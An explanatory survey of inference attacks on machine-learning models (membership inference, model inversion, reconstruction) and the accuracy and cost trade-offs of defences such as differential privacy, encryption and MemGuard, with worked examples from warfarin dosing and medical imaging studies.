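# The Privacy-Utility Trade-off of Defences Against Inference Attacks

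## Inference attacks, the defences against them, and what each defence costs

An inference attack is an attempt to deduce private information about people from a machine-learning model's outputs, from its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or from published statistics. The attacker does not need to break into the underlying database, so a hospital that guards its records well can still expose a patient by letting outsiders query a model trained on them.

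All defences against inference attacks have drawbacks. Adding noise to a model's answers, or to its training, makes it less accurate. Encryption mostly preserves accuracy but adds computing time, network traffic and delay. Researchers call this exchange of performance for privacy the privacy-utility trade-off. Utility is how well the protected model or statistic still does its job, by some stated measure. Leakage is how much a particular attacker learns about individuals with a particular attack.

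### What attackers try to learn

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can do harm in medicine, using the example of a model that predicts from a routine blood test whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in that model's training data had cancer. If an insurer holds an applicant's blood test, which on its own shows no disease, and can establish by querying the model that the record was in the training data, it learns that the applicant has had a cancer diagnosis. The paper adds that membership reveals much less when the training data come from the general population.

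Georg Kaissis, a co-author of that study, told Hellmich (2026) that an attacker needs access to the model, the target person's data, and computers that run similar models. Part of the person's record can be enough. In tests on emergency-department records, Knolle and colleagues found that some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

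Model inversion combines a model's output with some known facts about a person to infer a hidden attribute or input. In one early demonstration, researchers recovered rough images of faces from a model. Human reviewers matched the images to people in the training data with 95% accuracy, according to *Privacy attacks on AI models*, a text by the UK's data-protection regulator reposted by Wired-Gov. Model inversion is one method of attribute inference, which means deducing a sensitive property of a person, such as ancestry or a diagnosis.

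Reconstruction attacks recover whole or partial records from a model, its updates or published statistics. With language models, the usual form is training-data extraction. The attacker generates a large amount of text with the model, then looks for passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does, which suggests that they were memorised. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, reports that rare and unique passages are the most exposed. Medical records contain many such passages. Selecting the likely memorised text is a kind of membership inference, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work showing that extraction can be reduced to membership inference.

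Some attribute inference does not depend on whether the person was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a model that finds a strong correlation between people's visible features and their genetic risk of a disease. Anyone could then use the correlation to infer a stranger's risk, even if the developer never held that stranger's records. A useful model cannot avoid this, because its purpose is to find patterns that hold for new people. Shokri and colleagues therefore ask only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

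### Why models leak

Models behave differently on records they were trained on, typically by making slightly more confident predictions. A membership attack tests for that difference.

Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that works without access to the target model's training data. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data, keeping track of which records went into each. The attacker then queries the shadow models, labels each answer "in" or "out" according to whether the record was in that model's training data, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Finally, the attacker gives this classifier the target model's answer on the record in question. Against models that commercial services had built from 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing.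 On Texas hospital discharge records, it exceeded 70%.

Overfitting is the best-known cause of leakage. An overfitted model does better on its training records than on new ones, and an attacker can use that gap to identify the training records. But good training practice does not eliminate leakage. Knolle and colleagues trained models on seven medical datasets, taking explicit steps against overfitting, and then ran likelihood-ratio attacks on them. These attacks compare how probable the model's confidence on a record would be with and without that record in training. They did little better than guessing on average across all records, but succeeded almost every time for a small group of patients.

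Increasing the model's size exposed more patients to attack. On a set of 16,523 skin photographs, the share of patients facing near-perfect attacks rose from zero with a small network to about one in ten with a much larger one that diagnosed better. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so the study counted each photograph as one patient. The most exposed records also came disproportionately from small groups. Among emergency records, the share of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, was 126% higher in the most vulnerable 1% than in the whole dataset.

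Knolle and colleagues connect these results to a theory that when a dataset contains many unusual cases, a model has to fit them more or less individually to reach the best possible accuracy on new patients. If the theory is right, this memorisation contributes to both accuracy and leakage, so a defence that suppresses it will tend to reduce accuracy, especially on rare conditions.

### Hits and false alarms

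Two rates describe an attack better than a single accuracy figure, which hides the errors that matter most to an attacker. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly identifies as members.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people were in a hospital's training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 10% would correctly flag 500 of them as members and wrongly flag 900 others, so most of the people it flagged would not be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only nine people. Even an attack that finds only a few dozen members at that rate is dangerous, because those people could hardly deny being in the data. Researchers therefore now commonly report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

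Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, think even this standard makes the attacks look more effective than they are. They consider membership inference a real threat only if it works with reasonable resources against an accurate model that does not overfit, and if at least 95% of the records it labels as members are members when one candidate in ten is. The data must also make a sensitive disclosure possible. They argue that an attacker can learn a hidden attribute for certain only if the training data cover a whole population, since otherwise the matching record could belong to someone else with similar attributes. But if the data cover everyone, membership is already known. None of the attacks they reviewed met all the conditions, and they conclude that developers who measure privacy with these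 attacks may sacrifice utility unnecessarily.

The argument about lookalikes does not remove the concern about the immunotherapy model, where membership in the training data is itself the secret. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such cases exist. The evidence on how reliable the attacks are is mixed. The near-perfect attacks that Knolle and colleagues measured relied on 200 models trained for the audit, half with each record and half without, and few outsiders could match that. When the same researchers simulated an attacker with one borrowed reference model and two public chest X-ray models as targets, the attack had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those scores are too low to identify a typical patient as a member with confidence, but they are weak evidence about the risk to the most exposed patients.

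### Differential privacy as a limit on attackers

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Differential privacy (DP) avoids this problem by limiting every possible attack. It adds enough randomness to a computation that one person's data barely changes the probability of any result.

In the formal definition, as Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give it, M is a randomised procedure that takes in a dataset and produces a result, such as a table or a trained model. D and D′ are "neighbouring" datasets, identical except that one includes a certain person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible results,

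Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails, and developers usually set it no higher than one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of both mean stronger protection.

The consequence for an attacker follows in one step. Let S be all the results that would lead the attacker to declare "this person was in the data". If the person was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

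true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) states the bound in this form. The bound holds regardless of the attacker's method, computing power or outside knowledge. The table below applies it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ set to zero. The last column follows from the same bound if one candidate in ten is a member, as Jebreel and colleagues assume.

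| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest possible share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

At ε = 1 the attacker can find at most 27 of every 10,000 members, and most of its identifications will be wrong. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which is no limit. Kairouz and colleagues also prove a companion inequality that limits how rarely an attacker can miss a member, and the 99.97% figure comes from that. In practice, ε = 8 rules out almost nothing at this false-positive rate.

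These are upper bounds, and real attacks often fall far below them. A model with ε = 8 may resist every attack anyone has tried, but that is an empirical result the bound does not guarantee. Even a small ε can allow an attacker some success by some measures. If half the candidates are members and the attacker does not mind false alarms, ε = 1 still allows correct guesses up to 73% of the time.

Privacy loss also adds up. If an organisation publishes k results from the same data, each with an (ε, δ) guarantee, the combined guarantee can be as weak as (kε, kδ). Kairouz and colleagues worked out the exact combined loss, which is often smaller when there are many results and a slightly larger δ is allowed. Practitioners call the total loss they will allow a privacy budget, and each release uses up part of it.

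### Whose data, and how much of it

Interpreting an ε requires knowing what unit of data it protects. The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one person's data, but a developer can choose a smaller unit, such as one record, one purchase or one passage of text. The choice affects how much noise the guarantee requires.

OpenDP's *The Local Model*, documentation from an open-source differential privacy project, uses taxi trips to compare protecting a whole person with protecting a single trip. Protection for a whole person prevents an attacker from learning whether someone took any taxis. Protection for a single trip hides that trip but may reveal roughly how often the person travels. If people take up to ten trips each, trip-level protection needs only a tenth of the noise for the same ε. Two organisations can therefore publish the same ε but offer very different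 protection.

Record-level protection weakens when one patient contributes many records. One mammography dataset that Knolle and colleagues used holds 360,159 images from 19,429 women, an average of more than 18 each. A guarantee of ε = 1 per image can weaken to about ε = 18 for a woman with 18 images, which is no meaningful limit. In models with record-level protection at ε = 1, Knolle and colleagues found some patients whose exposure exceeded what the guarantee would allow for a single record. They recommend applying the guarantee to each patient's records as a whole. Language models have the same problem, because developers usually cut training text into fixed-length sequences. Sequence-level protection covers a fact that appears in one sequence much better than one that recurs in hundreds.

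### Noise on outputs

The simplest family of defences, called output perturbation, changes what a model or a statistical office releases. An operator can round a model's confidence scores, return only the most likely answer, or add random noise to the scores or to a published table. This requires little extra computing, but it gives users less detail. For example, a doctor might see "pneumonia" instead of a 78% chance of pneumonia.

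Output perturbation protects against people who see only the released answers, but not against someone who obtains the model's parameters or against the operator, who has the original data. Many versions are empirical defences, which their designers test against known attacks without proving that they protect privacy. Others calibrate the noise to satisfy DP, in which case each new answer normally uses up some of the privacy budget.

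The trade-off also depends on who adds the noise. In what OpenDP calls the central model, people give their raw data to an organisation and trust it to add noise before publishing. In the local model, each person's phone or laptop adds noise before sending the data, so the organisation never sees the true values. The local model removes the need to trust the organisation but makes the combined statistics less accurate.

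### Noise in training

Developers can instead build the protection into the model. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence on every training update and adds random noise. Kairouz and colleagues prove that further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken its guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker queries the finished model without limit or downloads its parameters.

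The main drawback of adding noise is lower accuracy, and the loss varies so widely that a result for one model and dataset is a poor guide to another. Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, trained three image-recognition networks on sensor readings and raised the amount of noise in steps. Accuracy of the largest network, AlexNet, fell by 3–4% on heartbeat recordings and by 35% on data for detecting faults in cars. The two smaller networks lost 1–2% on the heartbeat recordings and 13–18% on the car data.

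DP-SGD protects the people in the training data from whoever later uses the model, but not from the developer, who needs their raw records for training. It also does not protect the people who query the model. A patient who sends a scan to a DP-trained model on a remote server still reveals the scan to the server's operator.

### Cryptographic protection

Cryptography and special hardware can hide data from the computer that processes it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Trusted hardware isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can prove which code is running.

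Multi-party computation needs many rounds of messages and a lot of bandwidth, while homomorphic encryption needs few messages but an enormous amount of computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use one or both methods to run transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It cites an estimate that transformers run roughly 10,000 times slower under approximate homomorphic encryption than on unprotected data.

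Trieu and colleagues compared DP, multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption. The table gives their results for AlexNet classifying heartbeats. The response times come from a simulation with 70 simultaneous users and include queueing time.

| Defence | Time to compute a prediction | Total response time | Energy per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.044 seconds | 0.185 seconds | 0.0011 Wh |
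| Multi-party computation, three parties | 11.4 seconds | 77 seconds | 0.50 Wh |
| Homomorphic encryption | 664 seconds | 3,102 seconds | 20 Wh |

Multi-party computation left accuracy practically unchanged. Homomorphic encryption came close to the original accuracy with the model's numbers stored in six bits. The version used for timing stored them in four bits to reduce computation, and this coarser rounding lowered AlexNet's accuracy by a few percentage points.

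Cryptographic guarantees also depend on assumptions. Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed assume that every party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. Some also assume that certain parties will not share information with one another. Protecting against participants who cheat adds considerably more overhead.

### Different attackers

On the figures above DP looks thousands of times cheaper than encryption, but the two defences do different jobs. UK regulators separate input privacy, which concerns what the parties doing a computation can see, from output privacy, which concerns what anyone can infer from its result. The ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?* notes that output privacy reduces the risk from results whether or not the computation also provides input privacy. (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies; the ICO is the Information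 Commissioner's Office, the country's data-protection regulator.)

Encryption protects a model's answer only until someone decrypts it. If the model is more confident about its training records than about other records, computing on encrypted data doesn't change that difference, even if the encryption works perfectly, and anyone who reads the decrypted answer can use it for membership inference.

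*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tests attacks on a method that lets hospitals study immune cells together without pooling their data. The final shared result consists of patterns of gene activity across cell types. From donors' scores on those patterns, a classifier could predict ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and sex with an AUC of 0.65. Encrypting the earlier steps would not change those figures, but cryptography does help against an attacker inside the collaboration. When sites shared their individual results openly, membership attacks scored 0.61 at sites with 130 donors and 0.98 at sites with only 20. Secure aggregation hides these individual results by revealing only the combined total.

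If a hospital runs a model on its own machines and lets outsiders query it, encrypting the computation therefore does not protect against those outsiders. The hospital needs to add noise during training or to the outputs. A patient who wants a prediction from a company's server without showing it any medical data needs cryptographic protection, which differential privacy (DP) cannot replace at any value of ε. In tests by Trieu and colleagues, the DP-trained model answered in a fifth of a second, but the server could read every heartbeat recording it received. The homomorphic version hid the recordings from the server but took 52 minutes, and it gave no added protection to the heart-failure patient whose heartbeats had been used to train the model.

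## Warfarin dosing: privacy noise and patient harm

Losing even a few points of accuracy can be dangerous in some applications, though harmless in others. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, therefore measured the effect of differential privacy on patients' rates of stroke, bleeding and death. They studied models that choose a patient's starting dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They attacked the models, trained differentially private versions, and simulated what would happen to patients whose doctors relied on those versions.

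### The dosing model

The right dose of warfarin can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose, measure how quickly the blood clots, and adjust the dose over the following weeks. They record clotting time as an INR (international normalised ratio), which is about 1 in people who take no anticoagulant. The target INR for most warfarin patients is between 2 and 3.

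Two genes explain much of the variation in warfarin dose. VKORC1 helps the body recycle vitamin K, the process that warfarin blocks, and CYP2C9 affects how the body breaks the drug down. Together with age and height, they account for 54% of the variation. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium pooled patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression that predicts a patient's stable dose as a weighted sum of genetic variants, age, height, weight, race and other medicines taken.

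Fredrikson and colleagues rebuilt this model from the records of 2,644 patients and kept the records of another 853 for testing. The consortium's data were already public in de-identified form, but the study used them to stand in for similar records that hospitals keep private while publishing the models built on them.

### From dose to genotype

Doctors use the model to predict a dose from a patient's genes, and model inversion reverses this to infer the patient's VKORC1 genotype (G/G, A/G or A/A) from the dose. The attacker can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose, age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each attribute is among patients and how large the model's errors tend to be, both of which researchers often publish.

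The attacker lists every possible patient record that fits the known facts and runs each one through the model. Each record gets a weight, which is larger if the predicted dose is close to the real one and if the record's attributes are common. The attacker then adds up the weights for each genotype and picks the highest total. In symbols, the score of genotype g is

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d).

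The sum runs over the candidate records x that have genotype g. Here f(x) is the dose the model predicts, y is the patient's real dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the real dose given that prediction, and each p is the frequency of one attribute.

In a hypothetical example, a patient's genotype is the only unknown. The model predicts a dose of 6 mg a day for G/G (36% of patients), 4.5 mg for A/G (34%) and 3 mg for A/A (30%), with a typical error of 1 mg. If the patient takes 3.2 mg a day, the formula gives a probability of about 66% for A/A, up from 30%, and under 2% for G/G, down from 36%.

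The attack predicted the VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model that the researchers trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 percentage points more accurate. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than always guessing the most common variant, which is right 75% of the time, so the relationship was probably too weak for a linear model to exploit. A follow-up by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, extended inversion to decision trees and face recognition by using the models' confidence scores.

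### Two private versions

The study tested two ways of making the dosing model differentially private. One of them, the functional mechanism, modifies ordinary regression, which finds the weights that minimise the total squared error. That error is a formula whose coefficients depend on the patients' data, and the mechanism adds random noise to those coefficients before minimising it.

With private histograms, the data holder instead sorts patients into groups with similar attributes, adds noise to the group counts, and generates an artificial dataset from the noisy counts. Anyone can then train an ordinary regression on the artificial records. The study used coarse groups, splitting each numeric attribute, such as age, into just two ranges.

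Fredrikson and colleagues generated 100 private models with each method at each of five values of ε, from 0.25 to 100. At every ε, histograms leaked more about VKORC1 than private regression did. Attacks on the histograms reached about 63% accuracy, which was higher than the accuracy of the attack on the undefended regression. One likely reason is that an artificial dataset preserves relationships among all the attributes, whereas a regression reveals only how they relate to the dose.

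### Ninety simulated days

To measure harm, the researchers ran a simulated clinical trial based on a real one. They drew patients from the 853 they had kept for testing. A mathematical model of the body predicted each patient's INR from genes, demographics and the doses taken so far.

The trial compared three ways of choosing the first doses. The standard group took 10 mg on each of the first two days. The undefended regression set the dose in the genomic group, and a differentially private model set it in the private group. From day 3, doses in all three groups were adjusted according to INR, though the models' predictions still scaled the adjustments until day 7. From day 8 to day 90, every group followed the same protocol. The researchers used published clinical data to convert each simulated day's INR into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, then added up the risks.

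The table compares the attack results with the trial results. The attack column covers VKORC1 and private regression only.

| ε | Genotype attack | Risks compared with the standard fixed dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | About 5 points better than guessing at ε = 1; no more accurate on training patients than on others | Stroke, bleeding and death all higher with both methods |
| 5 | More accurate on training patients than on others | All higher, except bleeding with histograms |
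| 20 and 100 | Nearly as accurate as against the undefended model | Stroke and death lower; bleeding clearly lower only with histograms |

At values of ε up to 5, risk increased by as much as 26%. The comparison is even worse because a fixed starting dose uses no patient data and leaks nothing. A hospital that insisted on ε = 5 or below would have protected both privacy and health better by using no model at all. In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Fredrikson said that the ideal defence would make genotypes much harder to guess without adding any health risk, which none of the five values achieved.

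The 26% is a relative increase, so the number of additional deaths depends on how many patients would have died anyway. The benefits at ε = 20 and above are also less certain than the table suggests. By 2014, real randomised trials had not confirmed that genetic information improves warfarin treatment, so the gain from the undefended model had been shown only in simulation. Still, the simulated trial revealed a harm that a simple accuracy score would miss. The private models directly influenced only the first week of treatment, after which doctors used measurements to guide dosing, but the models' errors increased the risk over the full 90 days.

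### McSherry's objection

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to this line of work in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". He objected that much of the inference works on people who were never in the data. The gene VKORC1 affects how much warfarin a person needs, so anyone who knows the dose can better guess the genotype. This link is a medical fact, like the one between visible features and genetic risk in Shokri and colleagues' example, and differential privacy does not guarantee that it stays hidden.

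In the study, the attack beat guessing by up to 22 percentage points on patients in the training data, and was about 3 points less accurate on patients outside it. Roughly 19 of the 22 points therefore did not depend on whether the patient's record was in the data.

Most of the attack's success came from the medical relationship between gene and dose. At ε = 1, the attack did only slightly better than guessing, so the noise must have worked mainly by damaging that relationship in the model. The model needs the same relationship to choose good doses. The lower risk of inference and the higher risk of stroke were therefore largely two effects of the same damage, which undermines the study's interpretation of its privacy results. Fredrikson and colleagues call for better mechanisms, but a mechanism that allowed accurate dosing at ε = 1 would probably make the genotype easy to infer again.

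The remaining 3 points are a real leak about participants. They persisted when the researchers divided the data in other ways, and differential privacy is meant to prevent this kind of leak. With private regression, the gap between participants and other patients disappeared at ε = 1 but was back at ε = 5, where the simulated patients were still worse off than on the fixed dose. So even by McSherry's standard, no tested value of ε both removed the participants' extra exposure and improved their treatment. However, the leak was much smaller than the headline result implied, and a hospital might reasonably accept an average gap of 3 points. It would first need to check whether a few patients have far greater exposure than the average, as Knolle and colleagues later found with membership attacks.

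The objection does not change the clinical result. A hospital that wanted only to hide who took part would still have had to add the noise, and the consequences for patients would have been the same.

Two of the warfarin researchers later used a measure that separates the two kinds of inference. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) compared an attacker's success on people in the training data with success on people outside it. Differential privacy provably limits this difference. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 response by privacy experts to a paper on US census data, relies on the same distinction.

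### When a general pattern is a privacy risk

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, accept much of McSherry's argument but dispute its conclusion. They tested earlier attribute-inference attacks on census and hospital records. The attacks revealed little that could not be found by imputation, which fills in a missing value from general patterns without access to the model under attack. Three of the attacks were usually less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

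However, imputation requires the attacker to already know the general patterns. Jayaraman and Evans argue that if the attacker learns these patterns from the model, the model has created a risk for everyone the patterns apply to, including people who were never in the data. They tested this by trying to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. The table shows the share of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses that were right.

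| Records the attacker already had | Imputation, without the model | Attack using the model's answers | Attack using the model's internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the model, but when the attacker had only 50, access to the model's internal workings doubled the share of correct guesses. Differentially private training did not remove this risk. Jayaraman and Evans thus agree with McSherry about what differential privacy can do, but disagree about whether a harmful inference from a general pattern counts as a privacy problem.

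McSherry has the stronger argument in the warfarin case. More than 50 papers had proposed genetic dosing formulas by early 2013, so an attacker could learn the connection between VKORC1 and dose from published research. The counter-argument is more persuasive when a model finds a sensitive pattern that nobody has published. Record-level noise would not help in that case either, but restricting access to the model might. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest access controls for cases where privacy and utility are fundamentally opposed.

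Private regression has improved since 2014. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023) tested a newer version of the functional mechanism on the same consortium's data, from 5,052 patients, and reported that it outperformed the original. Dose prediction remains imprecise. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a more recent paper on warfarin models, reports that a properly tested linear regression misses the stable dose by an average of 10–11 mg a week. Nobody appears to have repeated the simulated trial with newer privacy methods, and no clinical study of a differentially private dosing model seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The 26% figure is best read as a result about two early mechanisms and a small dataset.

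### Very weak guarantees in medical imaging

A decade after the warfarin study, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) asked how much noise a defence needs if it only has to stop reconstruction. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, they trained models with DP-SGD at values of ε that most specialists consider meaningless, up to a trillion.

The researchers used three datasets, which their preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), describes in more detail. RadImageNet has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 categories. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers sorted by whether the patient needed immediate treatment. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, in which a model must outline the liver and any tumour.

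The study considered three attackers. The worst-case attacker already has the target image and only needs to match it to what the training process reveals. A "relaxed" attacker lacks the image but has a tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must judge which has happened. The researchers calculated upper limits on the success of these two attackers. The "realistic" attacker knows the images' dimensions but not their contents, and the researchers tested it by experiment.

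The realistic attacker runs the central server in federated learning, an arrangement in which hospitals train a shared model by sending updates instead of patient records. The server tells each hospital what network to train, and adds a layer designed to copy the input. Suppose one unit in that layer computes z = w·x + b, where x is the image, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The hospital's update contains the gradients, which show how the model's error L changes with each parameter:

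∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) × x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z.

Dividing the first by the second gives x, the complete image. The server also makes the hospital process one image at a time so that the images do not mix. A hospital that inspected the network would notice the manipulation. With a normal batch of 3,328 images, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of RadImageNet images even without a defence.

The table gives the main results. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for random and 100% for perfect classification. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one. In the last two columns, the higher ε applies to RadImageNet.

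| Measure | No DP | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, MCC | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| HAM10000, MCC | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% |
| MSD Liver, liver Dice | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 91.2% |
| MSD Liver, tumour Dice | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% |
| MSD Liver, worst-case limit on reconstruction | 100% | 1.7% | 18% | 74% | 100% |
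| All datasets, images recovered by the realistic attacker | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 1, a strong privacy guarantee, the skin model was only slightly better than chance and the liver model could not find tumours. Both were trained on small datasets. The model trained on RadImageNet, which has over 100 times as many images as HAM10000, kept 90% of its performance. A smaller dataset generally needs more noise for the same ε, because training uses each record more often. This probably explains part of the harm in the warfarin study, which had only 2,644 training patients.

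At ε = 10⁹, there was no detectable loss of performance on the small datasets over five training runs, and the attack still recovered nothing. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent. They also warn against treating the result as permission to use any ε, since future attacks may come closer to the theoretical limits. Even in their own tests, the attacker recovered 39% of the liver images almost perfectly at ε = 10¹⁵.

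### What a very large epsilon leaves open

An ε of a billion can stop this attack because reconstruction requires the attacker to recover thousands of pixel values separately. DP-SGD caps the total size of the gradient, so each pixel contributes only a tiny amount, and a little noise on every value can hide it. An attacker who already has the image can instead calculate the gradient it would produce and look for that whole pattern at once.

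In the HAM10000 test at ε = 10⁹, the noise along any one such pattern had a standard deviation of 2% of the maximum gradient size. A gradient of that maximum size would stand out by 50 standard deviations, so an attacker who saw the update could confirm with near certainty that the image was in it. The formal bound on membership inference also gives no useful guarantee, since it multiplies the false-positive rate by e to the power of a billion.

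Ziller and colleagues accept this. They describe their approach as a compromise for hospitals that cannot get adequate accuracy without giving up protection against membership inference, a threat they consider of very low practical relevance. They argue that patients care more about someone recovering their scans, and that an attacker who already has a scan has little reason to attack the model. This is plausible for a general collection of X-rays, but it doesn't hold for Knolle and colleagues' immunotherapy model, where membership in the training data reveals a cancer diagnosis. Georgios Kaissis is a co-author of both studies.

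Outsiders who see only the finished model have a much harder task than a server that sees every update. The noise might also hinder their membership attacks, but the imaging study tested only reconstruction. A very large ε would not have protected the warfarin patients' genotypes either. At ε = 100, model inversion already worked nearly as well as with no defence, because the dosing model had kept the medical relationship that made it useful.

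## MemGuard: adding noise to a model's confidence scores

The defences in the warfarin and imaging studies added noise before or during training, so they damaged the model itself. MemGuard changes only a trained model's confidence scores, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In *MemGuard* (2019), Jia, Salem and colleagues designed it to block membership inference without ever changing the model's top answer. They argued that changing even 1% of answers might be intolerable in medicine or finance.

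### How MemGuard chooses the noise

Many membership attacks, like the one by Shokri and colleagues, depend on a classifier trained on model scores. A small, carefully chosen change to the input can make such a classifier give the wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. MemGuard adds noise to the model's scores to turn them into adversarial examples for the attacker's classifier.

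The defender first trains its own attack classifier, using the model's scores on records that were in the training data and records that were not. Given a record's list of scores s, this classifier returns g(s), the estimated probability that the record was in the training data. The defender does not know which classifier a real attacker will use, but a change to the scores that fools one classifier often fools others built for the same task.

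When a query arrives, MemGuard searches for the smallest change r that makes the classifier's output g(s + r) equal 0.5, which is no better than a guess. The new scores must be probabilities that add up to 1, and the top answer must stay the same. MemGuard adjusts the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, because any set of logits converts into valid probabilities. The target is 0.5 because an attacker who knew that the defence always made the classifier wrong could reverse its answers.

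MemGuard then decides at random whether to apply the change. The operator sets a budget B for the average distortion. (Jia and colleagues call this budget epsilon, but it has nothing to do with the epsilon of differential privacy.) If d is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, the probability of applying them is

p = min(B/d, 1).

The average distortion, p × d, therefore never exceeds B. If adding noise would not bring g closer to 0.5, MemGuard leaves the scores unchanged.

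MemGuard derives its random number from the query, after rounding the query's values, so the same record always gets the same scores. If it made a fresh random choice for every query, an attacker could submit the same record many times, receive two different lists of scores, and work out from their frequencies which list was genuine.

### A three-class example

Suppose a model chooses between three diagnoses for a chest X-ray. The numbers here are hypothetical.

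| | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Neither | Defender's estimate of membership, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.8 |
| Altered scores | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.5 |

The distortion is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.60. With a budget of 0.3, MemGuard would alter the scores for half of such X-rays, and the average value of g would fall from 0.8 to 0.65. With a budget of 0.6 or more, it would alter them every time. Pneumonia is the top answer in both rows, so the model's accuracy cannot fall.

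The noise can mislead anyone who uses the scores as probabilities. If a doctor treats patients at once when the score is above 80% and orders another scan when it is below, this patient may get an unnecessary scan. MemGuard can also raise the model's confidence in an uncertain diagnosis, because when the defender's classifier predicts that a record is probably not a member, MemGuard has to make the record's scores look more like a member's. Neither error would show up in the model's accuracy.

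### The original results

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on records of places people had visited, Texas hospital records, and images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients. Without a defence, the best attack was right 81% of the time on the location data, 74% on the hospital records and 63% on the tissue images, where guessing would score 50% on each. MemGuard reduced every attack to the accuracy of guessing at an average distortion of about 0.8 on the location data and about 0.7 on the tissue images.

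Those distortions are large. An average distortion of 0.8 means moving an average of 40 percentage points of probability between answers, because the measure counts both the loss from one answer and the gain to another. But competing defences changed the answers themselves. Model stacking, which combines three classifiers trained on separate data, also reduced attack accuracy to about 50%, but it changed 56% of the model's answers on the location data. At the same average distortion, MemGuard reduced attack accuracy more than any other defence in the comparison, including DP-SGD.

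### Attacks that use only the answer

Because MemGuard never changes the top answer, it cannot affect an attack that ignores the scores. The simplest is the gap attack, which labels a record a member whenever the model answers correctly. The attacker needs to know the correct answer and to make one query. If half the candidates are members, the attack's accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records)/2.

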